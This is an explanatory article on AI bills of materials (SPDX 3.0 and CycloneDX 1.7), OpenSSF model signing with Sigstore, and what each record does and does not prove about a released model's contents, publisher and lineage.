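# AI bills of materials, model signing and machine-readable provenance for released models

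## What are these records, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers publish such models on hosting sites called model hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. People the developer has never met modify a model and publish their versions, which others then build on.

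A model's provenance is the record of who made it, from what, and how. Machine-readable provenance puts that record in a form that software can search and check. The two best-known kinds are the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured inventory of a model's parts and sources, and the model signature, a cryptographic mark that ties a set of files to whoever approved them. They serve different purposes, and much confusion comes from expecting one to do what the other does.

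### What a released model consists of

In practice, a released model is a folder of files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) lists the usual contents. The weight files, often a numbered series, hold named arrays of numbers and take up most of the space. A configuration file gives settings such as the model's dimensions. Tokenizer files specify how to convert text into the units the model processes. Some publishers add their own Python code. On Hugging Face, the README file serves as the model card, which is written mostly for people and describes the model's purpose, data, evaluation and limits.

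Running the model requires only some of this. vLLM is a program for running language models, and its *huggingface integration* page lists the configuration, the tokenizer and the weights among the things it loads, but not the model card. A model runs equally well whether its card is blank or carefully written, which matters for any proposal to put important information there.

The card does have a machine-readable part, a block of metadata at the top with fields for the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the model this one started from). As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the hub uses the base_model field to display a model's parent on its page. The hub also infers whether the relation is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization, unless the uploader specifies it. But the base_model entry comes from the uploader or their software, and if it is missing, the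 page shows no parent.

Inspecting the weights does not help either. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warns that an attacker who tampers with them can significantly harm users. A weight file is a long list of numbers that look much the same after tampering as before.

### How other people alter it

A derivative is a model made from another model, and a modifier is the person or organisation that makes and publishes it. Modifiers have four common methods.

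Fine-tuning continues the training of the base model on new data. It changes the weights and yields a complete new set of them.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights loaded on top of a base model, whose own weights stay unchanged. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a page of course notes, treats the exact base model and revision as the critical thing to document when releasing an adapter. The adapter is useless without its base, so anyone who wants to run it has to know what the base is. A modifier can also merge the adapter into the base and publish a single full model, which users can run without knowing the base.

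Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is a weighted average, α times the weight in one parent plus (1 − α) times the weight in the other, and the modifier's main decision is the value of α. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. Laufer and his co-authors found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives across the whole hub, which is compatible with the leaderboard figure because a leaderboard covers only a small, competitive part of a hub. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models are frequently more popular than their parents.

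Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the weight files throughout, though the model's behaviour may change little. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original through the base_model field.

These alterations accumulate over successive generations of models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. A model's lineage is the chain of base models from which it descends. Most downloads go to models with short lineages, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

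Models tend to lose documentation as they are adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licences also change in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they examined, usually from restrictive terms to permissive ones, and sometimes against the terms of the upstream model. These figures rely on links that uploaders declared, so they leave out derivatives with no named parent and describe the better-documented part of the hub.

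### A laboratory, a company and a pseudonym

Suppose a laboratory publishes a base model, B. A company fine-tunes B on its own data and publishes the result as F. A pseudonymous user merges F with another model, quantizes the merged model and uploads it as Q, without mentioning F or B. A developer finds Q, likes how it runs, and builds an application on it.

The events in this story are ordinary. The merge can be done in an evening on a home computer, and it is easy to leave a metadata field blank. Even a conscientious developer may not know that the laboratory or the company had any part in the model.

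### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

Most of the technical machinery comes down to four devices.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Because changing even one letter produces a hash with no visible resemblance to the original, comparing hashes can show that two files are identical but not that one is a slightly altered copy of the other.

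A signature is a value, made with a private key, that lets anyone check which key was used to sign a file and whether the file has changed since. If the laboratory signs B and somebody then alters a single weight, the check fails. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a signing format for models. OpenSSF says the signer lists the hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list once. NVIDIA reports signing each version of its models this way.

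An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example about how it was built. The company might sign the sentence "we made F by fine-tuning B on this dataset". Anyone can then check that the company made the statement, but the signature doesn't show that the statement is true, which is much harder to check.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signing events. If a thief signs a doctored copy of B in the laboratory's name and the event goes into the log, the laboratory can find the entry and warn others. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one log, Rekor, which the open-source signing project Sigstore uses for both models and ordinary software.

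### From software inventories to models

AI bills of materials derive from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. Work on SPDX, one of the main SBOM formats, began in 2010, before the present interest in AI. SBOMs became part of US policy on 12 May 2021, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. The order compares an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging.

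A widely cited case followed seven months later. Log4j is a free library for recording what a program does, and developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. In late November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in it, later known as Log4Shell, and the flaw became public before a general fix was ready. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, no list existed of who used Log4j or which products contained it, so organisations had to search their own systems and wait on their suppliers. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response.

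An SBOM should let an organisation find vulnerable copies of Log4j with a query. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, but none reported having used them this way. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation among recipients. Log4Shell is therefore a good argument for usable inventories, although it provides little evidence that those available in 2021 were usable.

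The argument has since grown stronger. ITPro's *Does your business need a software bill of materials?* reports that Mozilla used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 bugs in the Firefox browser. If flaws are found at that rate, people who run software will need to look up its components far more often.

Models raise the same question about components, along with some new ones. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) extends the SBOM to cover algorithms, data collection methods, frameworks, licensing and compliance with standards. The motive, according to Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), is that model repositories often have incomplete machine-readable documentation of provenance, licences, datasets and limitations. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*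 (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI welcomed minimum requirements agreed within the G7 and cited faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit.

The analogy with software is weaker for detecting components. A copy of Log4j buried in an application is hard to find, but a good enough scanner can recognise it. Q contains no copy of B's weight files for a scanner to match, because the company retrained the weights and the pseudonymous modifier averaged and rounded them. A bill of materials for Q will therefore list B only if somebody who knows the history records it or somebody manages to infer it from the weights.

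### Four claims that people run together

Someone who asks whether a model has "provenance" could be asking about any of four claims. Applied to the company's model F, they look like this:

| Claim | Example | Record that addresses it | What the record rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | F consists of these files, under this licence | AIBOM | The care and honesty of its author |
| Publisher | The company released these exact files | Signature, ideally with a transparency log | Control of a private key or an online identity |
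| Descent | F comes from B | base_model field, or an entry in an AIBOM | The modifier's word |
| Training | The company trained F on this data, by these steps | Attestation of training | The signer's word, unless there is independent evidence |

An AIBOM can hold entries on all four, which makes it a convenient place to look. But those entries may be false, and an unsigned AIBOM does not establish who wrote it.

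Claims about signing are the ones most often imprecise. Google argues for signing on the grounds that users should be able to verify a model's "integrity and provenance". A signature establishes integrity, but it establishes provenance only in the narrow sense of who released the files, not their earlier history. The pseudonymous modifier could create a key and sign Q with it. The signature would be valid, but the developer would learn only that the key's holder had approved Q, and nothing about F or B.

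Checking signatures more often would not close this gap. OpenSSF recommends verifying them when someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it as an input to another model. The modifier could do that last check, confirm that F is the company's work, and then publish Q without passing on any of this information.

### What accountability requires

Holding someone to account for a change to a model requires being able to find who made the change, show that they made it, and impose a consequence. A hub could remove the model, or customers could stop using the publisher's work, without a court being involved. Legal liability, which concerns who owes damages to whom, is a separate matter.

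Suppose F has a hidden fault and the company signed F under its own name. Anyone can find the company, and the signature shows that it approved those files. An investigator would also have to compare F with B to show that the fault entered during fine-tuning. This is possible because both models are public and the company named B as the base. The company has customers and a reputation, so it can easily be made to face consequences.

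Each step is harder with Q. An investigator looking for a person finds only an account name. The hub's records may show that this account uploaded Q, but Q has no stated lineage, so the investigator does not know which earlier models to compare it with and cannot easily tell whether the modifier introduced the fault or inherited it. The hub can close the account, but the owner loses little if opening another is easy.

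People also need to search in the other direction, from a faulty component to everything that depends on it, as many did in December 2021. The company may discover the fault in F and want to warn everyone affected. Nobody need have done anything wrong, and good records would help everyone involved. But a search for descendants of F won't find the developer's application, because the only person who knew of the connection left it out of the records.

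## What does an AI bill of materials record, and in what format?

An AIBOM is usually a text file in JSON, a notation that names each value so that programs can find it. The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) report that organisations often prefer SPDX for licensing and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities, though the two have comparable core abilities. Several of them helped design SPDX's fields for AI.

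### How SPDX describes a model

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, represents an inventory as a graph of elements connected by relationships. Each element, such as a model, dataset, file or organisation, has its own identifier. Each relationship has a starting element, a type from a fixed list, and one or more elements at the other end.

ISO (2026), in its draft of SPDX 3.0 as an international standard, gives a rule for reading these types: the name should complete a sentence that runs from the first element to the second. "F descendantOf B" means that F is a descendant of B, and "F trainedOn D" means that F has D as training data. A separate type, testedOn, covers evaluation data. The company that fine-tuned B to make F could record the descent like this:

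```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:rel-1",
  "creationInfo": "_:info",
  "from": "urn:example:F",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "to": ["urn:example:B"],
  "completeness": "complete"
}
```

The creationInfo line points to a block, omitted here, that gives the record's date and author. By putting "complete" in the last field, the company asserts that B is F's only ancestor. It could also have put "incomplete" or made no assertion.

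SPDX 3.0 has no separate relationship types for fine-tuning, merging and quantization, although Hugging Face's metadata distinguishes them. A merged model can have two parents in the "to" list, but the proportions of the merge have to go into free text or a general-purpose field. For an adapter, dependsOn fits better than descendantOf alone, because an adapter can't run without its base model.

The fields that describe each element are grouped into profiles, which are sets of fields and rules for one kind of use. Only the Core profile is compulsory. The AI profile covers models and AI applications, and the Dataset profile covers data. ISO's draft divides the main fields of the AI and Dataset profiles as follows.

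| | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, release time, supplier, download location, primary purpose, two licence entries | Type of model, information about training, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), performance metrics, limitations, energy use, use of sensitive personal information |
| Dataset | Name, originator, build time, release time, download location, primary purpose, type of data, two licence entries | Collection process, preprocessing, size, availability, confidentiality, known bias, presence of sensitive personal information |

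The record has two licence entries, one for the licence found in the files and one for the licence that the record's author concludes applies. Every element also needs an identifier and a note of who created the entry and when.

All the required fields for a model could describe any piece of software. The fifteen fields that the AI profile adds are optional, and so are the descendantOf and trainedOn relationships. The company could therefore publish a conformant record of F without mentioning B, the training data or F's limitations.

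An SPDX working group, whose meetings drew 92 participants, considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. Rajbahadur and colleagues explain that the group deliberately put adoption ahead of completeness, requiring only what real projects were most likely to have and what regulators or auditors would need. This makes a record easier to produce, but a reader can infer less from the fact that it conforms.

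Many of the optional fields hold free text. The company can describe F's training in a single passage, which a program can retrieve but can't reliably compare with another developer's. The energy entry is more structured, with separate amounts and units for training, fine-tuning and running the model. The company may enter an estimate instead of a measurement, but the entry has no field to show which it is. The levels in the safety risk field come from an EU method for assessing general product safety, so "high" in an SPDX record does not mean "high-risk" under the EU AI Act.

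SPDX also distinguishes "none" from "no information". Suppose the pseudonymous modifier who made Q from F records that Q is descended from NoneElement, a special value for an empty set. This would be false, because Q has ancestors. By using NoAssertionElement instead, the modifier would make no claim about Q's ancestry. ISO allows this value when an author has deliberately withheld the information, and adds that "no meaning shall be implied by doing so".

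### SPDX 3 as an international standard

The international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, covers version 2.2.1, which predates the AI and Dataset profiles. The SPDX project submitted version 3.0 to replace it, using a procedure for specifications that another body has already developed. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 16 March 2026 and has since moved it to the "close of voting" stage. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) has no notice of publication among its 2026 posts, which run to 12 October. Until ISO publishes the new edition, a contract that specifies SPDX by its ISO number refers to a version with no dedicated fields for models.

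The project is working on version 3.1. SPDX (2026) announced a first release candidate in January, for testing only, and warned that features may change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the AI and Dataset profiles, more information on provenance, and an increase from 59 to 76 relationship types.

### How CycloneDX describes a model

A CycloneDX record is mainly a list of components, with most details nested inside them. Machine learning models have had their own component type since version 1.5. Ecma International, a standards body for information technology, adopted the current version, 1.7, in December 2025 as the second edition of its standard ECMA-424.

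A model component can contain a modelCard object, which has named fields for the usual contents of a model card: the task, architecture, datasets, performance figures, known limitations, and ethical and fairness considerations. A second object, pedigree, contains the component's ancestors. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines pedigree as data on the lineage of software or how someone created or altered it, and provenance as the chain of custody and origin. The two overlap, but F's descent from B goes under pedigree.

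Another section, formulation, describes how something reached its present form, including how a developer trained a model. It breaks the process into workflows, tasks and steps. A declared formula gives the recipe for reproducing the result, while an observed formula records what happened when somebody ran it. For example, the company could declare that it trained F for three passes over the data, but an observed formula might show that the run stopped after two. The company can keep the formulation in a separate file with tighter access, so customers can see F's components without seeing the full recipe.

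The declarations section records claims of conformance to standards. The company could claim that F meets a security standard and attach evidence. The format also has places for counter-claims, counter-evidence, a level of confidence and the people who sign. The citations section attributes individual entries to the person, organisation or tool that supplied them. A reader could then see, for example, that a scanner supplied the hash and the company supplied the list of training data.

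### A record for model F

Suppose the company fine-tuned B on tickets from its customer support desk. A short CycloneDX record for F could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-06-01T09:00:00Z",
    "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Company" }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "model-f",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
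      "publisher": "Example Company",
      "name": "F",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824"
        }
      ],
      "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
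            "publisher": "Example Laboratory",
            "name": "B",
            "version": "2.1"
          }
        ],
        "notes": "Fine-tuned from B on support tickets."
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "task": "text-generation",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "data-tickets" } ]
        },
        "considerations": {
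          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Tested only in English.",
            "Unreliable on billing questions."
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "data-tickets",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Support tickets",
      "version": "2026-03",
      "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" } ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the first two top-level fields of a record, which identify the format and its version.

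The metadata block describes the bill of materials itself. Its manufacturer field contains the name of the organisation that created the record, which may not be the one that made the model. If a customer or scanning service wrote its own record of F, its name would go in that field, and the company would still be the publisher of F.

The components list has two entries, the model and the dataset. Other parts of the record can refer to each entry by its bom-ref. Programs use the type to identify what kind of component an entry is, and both people and programs use the name and version.

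The hash ties the entry to one exact file. F has several files, so a fuller record would list each one with its own hash. Without any hash, a reader could not tell whether a particular download was the "F, version 1.0" that the record describes.

The pedigree entry contains a small component that identifies B by publisher, name and version. Those details are enough for a person who knows the laboratory, but anyone can upload a model called B, so a hash of B's weights would identify it much more securely. The notes field records that the company fine-tuned B, because the list of ancestors would look the same if the company had quantized it instead.

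In modelCard, the approach field describes the kind of training and the task field describes what F is for. The datasets field refers to the second component by its label, data-tickets. That component gives the dataset's name, version and confidentiality label, but no location, because the company doesn't publish its tickets.

The record doesn't describe how the laboratory trained B, so a reader who wants to know must find the laboratory's own record. In a CycloneDX example, the ancestor has two links, one to its own bill of materials and one to a description of how its developer made it. A program could use such links to trace F's lineage back through several generations, as long as each developer in the chain had published a record.

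### Stating the same facts in SPDX

SPDX has a place for every fact in the record for F, though it spreads them over separate elements and relationships.

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| F is a model | Component type machine-learning-model | Element of the class AIPackage |
| The company published F | publisher | suppliedBy, pointing to an organisation |
| F's file has this hash | hashes | verifiedUsing |
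| F has this licence | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense and hasConcludedLicense relationships |
| F comes from B | B inside pedigree.ancestors | F descendantOf B |
| The company trained F on the tickets | Dataset reference inside modelCard | F trainedOn the dataset |
| F has these limitations | technicalLimitations | limitation |
| The company wrote the record | metadata.manufacturer | createdBy |

A converter that followed this table would still not produce a valid SPDX record, because SPDX requires a release time and a download location for F and the CycloneDX record has neither. If B and the dataset become full SPDX elements, they have required fields of their own. The dataset, for example, needs a download location even though the company keeps it private. Somebody has to supply the missing facts, because placeholders would satisfy the format without giving the reader any useful information.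 Even the minimal example published by the SPDX AI Working Group omits the release time and supplier, although ISO's draft requires both.

Conversion also loses structure. CycloneDX keeps F's two limitations as separate items, but SPDX allows only one limitation field per model, so a converter has to join them into one piece of text. Performance figures lose more structure. CycloneDX's example gives a speech model's word error rate as 3.2% on general English, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. An SPDX metric has only a name and a value, both text strings, so the test conditions and the interval have to go into one of them, where another program may not look for them.

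CycloneDX has one list for datasets used in a model's training or operation, while SPDX keeps training data and test data apart. A program that converts SPDX to CycloneDX can merge the two lists, but a program that converts the result back cannot tell which datasets belonged in which list. The distinction matters because a model trained on its own test data will score misleadingly well.

CycloneDX and SPDX both have general-purpose fields for material that fits nowhere else, and SPDX has an extension built to carry CycloneDX's name-value pairs. These can preserve the text of an entry. But according to ISO's draft, extensions are for cooperating parties who already understand them, so an ordinary SPDX program may carry the entry without being able to use it.

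*AIBoMGen* (2026) also warns that incompatibilities between the two formats confuse developers and make it harder for tools to work together. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own AI security framework field by field with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. It found minimal overlap with CycloneDX and treated SPDX as the more practical export format, though a different framework could have favoured CycloneDX. Neither format had an explicit place for some kinds of security evidence, such as rules for loading a model file safely or the results of probing a model as it runs.

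Few people will write these records by hand. In July 2026, *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco) described tools that automatically produce standards-compliant AIBOMs as scarce, and presented one for SPDX 3.0. That October, SPDX announced another, Pitloom, which extracts metadata from common model file formats. Such tools can't recover information missing from the files they read.

### Model cards and Croissant

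An AIBOM contains much of the same information as a model card. The SPDX working group reviewed existing model cards and similar documents to refine its list of fields, and CycloneDX includes a structured model card in the record. The main difference is that a model card describes one model, while an AIBOM can record the model as part of a larger system.

An application built on Q also contains a web framework, a database and dozens of libraries. One SPDX or CycloneDX record can cover all of them, so a security team could search for every application containing Q the same way it searches for a vulnerable version of Log4j. Rajbahadur and colleagues criticise model cards and dataset documentation for separating details about AI from this wider software. A model card is still the better place for explanation. "Tested only in English" fits in an AIBOM field, but a reader deciding whether to use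 F for French customers would want a few paragraphs on what went wrong when somebody tried it.

In a case study at a multinational company, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that an AIBOM could be used to generate parts of a model card and cover the company's legal and ethical checklists. They also interviewed ten practitioners, who considered the fields relevant but identified gaps. These results are encouraging but limited, since they come from one company and a few interviewees, and the researchers had helped create the format. On model hubs, AIBOMs are often filled in from model cards instead. OWASP's generator, for example, uses a model's Hugging Face page to fill in a CycloneDX record, so the quality of the AIBOM depends on the quality of the card.

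Croissant is a format for describing datasets from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its AI benchmarks. According to the SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications* page, Croissant is meant to make machine learning datasets easy to discover and use across tools. A Croissant file describes the files in a dataset and how their records are organised, so that a program can load the data without custom code. An AIBOM describes a dataset's contents in much less detail, but it connects the dataset to the models trained on it. The two work well together because the AIBOM can record that F was trained on a dataset and link to the Croissant file for the details.

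### Why a dataset is harder to record than a software library

A library such as Log4j has a name, numbered versions and an entry in a public registry. It also has a Package URL, a standard identifier that both formats support. The string pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 refers to the same release of Log4j wherever it appears, so two organisations can write matching records without coordinating.

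No single identifier is in general use for datasets. Some have a name on a hub or a number from an academic archive, but the same text also circulates in filtered, deduplicated and translated versions, often under similar names. The names two developers record may therefore not show whether they used the same data. Even the official CycloneDX example gives its training dataset the version "SNAPSHOT", which in software conventionally means a version that is still changing.

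A hash could replace the missing identifier if the developer kept an exact copy of the data. Keeping a copy is easy for a few thousand support tickets, but the text used to train a large language model can run to many terabytes. Developers also commonly filter that text, mix it with other sources and sample from it during training, so a hash of the original collection would not show which parts the model was trained on.

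Web data creates another difficulty because its sources change. SPDX has a value, scrapingScript, for datasets that the provider doesn't distribute and users must reassemble themselves, typically with a script that collects the data from the web. Two people who run the same script a year apart will probably get different data, since sites delete and edit pages. Both could truthfully name the same dataset in their records, whereas two people who download the same release of a library normally get identical files.

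A developer may keep its data confidential because it contains customers' messages, as the company's tickets do, or to keep it from competitors or avoid a dispute over copyright. SPDX lets an author grade a dataset's confidentiality on a four-level scale from "clear", for data anyone may distribute, to "red", for data restricted to named recipients. A reader can learn from the grade why they cannot inspect the data, but not whether the data contained an error that F has learned.

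Software dependencies are also easier to track than training data. If a program needs Log4j and the library is missing, the build or the program fails, so developers have to declare what they use, and tools can read that list. But nothing breaks if the company forgets to record F's training data. The best time to record it is during training, so some tools produce a signed AIBOM as the training runs.

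### A valid record can be false

Programs called validators check whether a record follows its format. For SPDX, ISO requires two checks. Structural validation compares the record with a schema, which specifies the required fields and the kinds of value each one can take. Semantic validation checks whether the record's elements relate to one another in permitted ways, not whether the record is accurate. Ecma International states that its CycloneDX standard defines no mechanism for enforcing a record's accuracy or completeness.

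A CycloneDX record that contains only the format name and the version number is valid, although it describes nothing. The record for F would also pass validation if the company deleted the whole pedigree object or replaced B with a model from a different laboratory.

The hash in that record is false too. It is a placeholder, the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello". A validator accepts it because it has 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone who downloaded F could hash the file and find the mismatch within minutes. The entry for the support tickets can't be checked this way, because the company has never published the tickets and the record contains no hash of them.

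## How does signing a model work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A hash in a bill of materials protects a reader only while nobody but the company can change it. An intruder who replaces F's weights on a hub can also replace the hash in F's record with one that matches the new weights. If the company signs its hashes, the intruder also needs the company's private key or access to its account to produce a valid signature.

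OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a public format for signing models. OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing software in April 2025. Some early adopters were already using a test format, and the release caused compatibility problems, as working group lead Mihai Maruseac recalled on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). In June 2025 the group published the format separately from the software so that people can write compatible tools in other programming languages.

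### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose the laboratory is ready to publish B. Its signing software hashes every file in the folder and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. For B the manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut short:

```
README.md                           9b1f...
config.json                         41c7...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    e05a...
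model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    7d32...
tokenizer.json                      c88e...
```

The software then puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for making signed claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about by name and hash; a predicate type, which labels the kind of claim; and a predicate, which holds the details. A program needs the label to distinguish "these files make up B" from "B scored 71% on this test". Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) gives the label for a model signature as model_signing/signature/v1.0.

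Next, the software signs the whole statement with the laboratory's private key, so one signature covers every path and hash in the manifest. It puts the statement and signature in an envelope, and the envelope in a Sigstore bundle. The bundle is a JSON file that also contains material for checking the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. OMS uses this bundle format even for signers who don't use Sigstore's services.

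```
model.sig (a Sigstore bundle)
├── verification material: public key, certificate or log entry
└── envelope
    ├── signature
    └── in-toto statement
        ├── predicate type: model_signing/signature/v1.0
        └── the files and their hashes
```

The laboratory uploads model.sig beside the weights. Because the signature is a separate file, the laboratory can sign a model it released years ago without repackaging it. But anyone who re-uploads the weights can leave model.sig out. The copy will still run, and a user who tries to verify it will find no signature, just as if the laboratory had never signed the model.

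Red Hat explains why simpler ways of signing a folder suit models badly. If the laboratory packed everything into one file and signed that, a user who wanted only the tokenizer would have to download and check many gigabytes of weights. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every file would pass verification, although the model might produce nonsense. With OMS, the mixture fails verification because the laboratory never signed a manifest containing that combination.

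### What happens during verification

A user who downloads B runs a command like this one:

```
model_signing verify B --signature model.sig \
    --identity release@lab.example \
    --identity_provider <the signer's login provider>
```

The software checks that the signature on the statement is valid and that it belongs to the identity in the command. It then hashes the files on the user's own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If S is the statement, σ the signature, pk the public key and hᵢ the hash that the manifest gives for file i, B passes when

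Verify(pk, S, σ) = true, and H(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every i,

with no files missing and none added. The signature shows that the laboratory approved the manifest, and the hashes show that the user has the files in it. The check relies on how hard it is to find two different files with the same hash. Nobody has publicly done so for SHA-256.

Red Hat demonstrates signature verification on one of IBM's Granite models. It signs the model's folder and verifies it successfully, then deletes the configuration file and verifies again. The second verification fails with the error "Signature mismatch", although the weights are unchanged.

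The user has to supply the expected signer's identity, because the software cannot determine whose model the user meant to download. Without that requirement, the check would be nearly worthless, because a valid signature from anyone would pass.

A hub can also verify a model when somebody uploads it and show a badge on the model's page. Users who trust the hub can rely on the badge, and others can run the check themselves. Either way, the result applies to the files as they were when the check ran. Maruseac suggests that some users will verify a model once, right after download, and then keep it in storage that nobody can alter. He also hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify models before loading them, which would protect people who never run the check themselves.

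### Whose key is it?

A signature made with any private key will verify against the matching public key, so the user also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the laboratory. OMS supports several ways of linking the key to the laboratory.

In the simplest arrangement, the laboratory generates a key pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public one, perhaps on its website. The signature doesn't include a name. A user who gets the public key from the laboratory's website can connect the signature to the laboratory, but a user who finds the key alongside the model learns only that somebody signed it. Still, if the pseudonymous modifier signs every release with the same key, users can tell that one person made them all, and the modifier can build a reputation without giving a name.

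A certificate ties a public key to a name. Usually a certificate authority issues it after checking the name, so its value depends on how carefully the authority checks. Signers can also issue their own certificates and put any name on them. Red Hat notes that many organisations have policies against accepting such certificates.

Sigstore's "keyless" signing does use a key, but the signer doesn't have to look after it. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties a new key to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the statement, and Rekor, the transparency log, records the signature and certificate. If someone downloads B a year later, the certificate will have expired, but the log entry will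 show that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid.

A laboratory can have an automated process on GitHub or Google Cloud log in and sign instead of a person, and the certificate then identifies that process. For a GitHub workflow, the identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch, which is more informative than an employee's email address. However, anyone who can edit the workflow may be able to sign as the laboratory.

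| | Key pair | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore keyless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs beforehand | The signer's public key | The authority's root certificate | The signer's login identity and provider |
| What the signature reveals | That the holder of this key signed | The name that the authority checked | An email address or automated process, normally in a public log |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The private key | Control of the account or process |
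| How the signer can respond | Tell users to stop trusting the key | Ask the authority to revoke the certificate | Recover the account and warn users about the false entries |

Anyone who steals the laboratory's private key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the laboratory's own. A signature made with a key that has no certificate also carries no reliable date, so the laboratory can't tell users to trust everything signed before the theft. It has to retire the key and re-sign every model it still wants people to trust. Revoking a certificate is simpler, but it protects only users whose software checks for revocations. Version 1.1 of the signing software lets signers keep the key on a hardware device, such as a USB security key, where it is harder to copy.

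OpenSSF recommends Sigstore mainly because signers don't have to keep a long-lived key that they could lose. An attacker who takes over the laboratory's account can still produce valid signatures, but Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records each one with a date, so the laboratory can disown it.

An insider who controls a company's signing process can get a valid signature, and Sigstore's log exposes the insider only if somebody is watching it. Sigstore's claim that with the log a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company" is therefore too strong. Its later documentation tells signers to monitor the log for their own identities and describes a monitoring tool as still in development. Companies can also run a private copy of Sigstore, whose log outsiders may not be able to inspect.

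With keyless signing, a hobbyist who quantizes models and logs in with a personal email address puts that address in a permanent public log. They can avoid this by opening a new email account for signing. Sigstore will accept the new account because it can verify only that the signer controls the account, not who the signer is.

### One changed weight

Suppose the laboratory has signed B, and an attacker changes one of its several billion weights from 0.25 to 0.5 before uploading a copy. The hash of the file that contains the weight no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could try to fix the mismatch, with the results below.

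| What the attacker does | Signature on the manifest | Hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the weight only | Valid, from the laboratory | One doesn't match | Fails |
| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | Invalid | All match | Fails |
| Writes a new manifest and signs it | Valid, from the attacker | All match | Fails if the user asked for the laboratory's identity |

In the last row, the result depends on which signer identity the user typed into the command. If the attacker has persuaded the user that the laboratory signs as release@1ab.example, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l, the doctored copy will pass verification.

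A failed check doesn't show what changed or how much it matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the README would cause the same failure as a hidden fault in the weights, unless the laboratory had left the README out of the manifest. Splitting the same weights into three files instead of two would also cause it, even though the model would be unchanged. The software's design would allow each named array of weights to be hashed separately, which could let signatures survive that kind of repackaging, but for now Sigstore supports only whole files and pieces of files.

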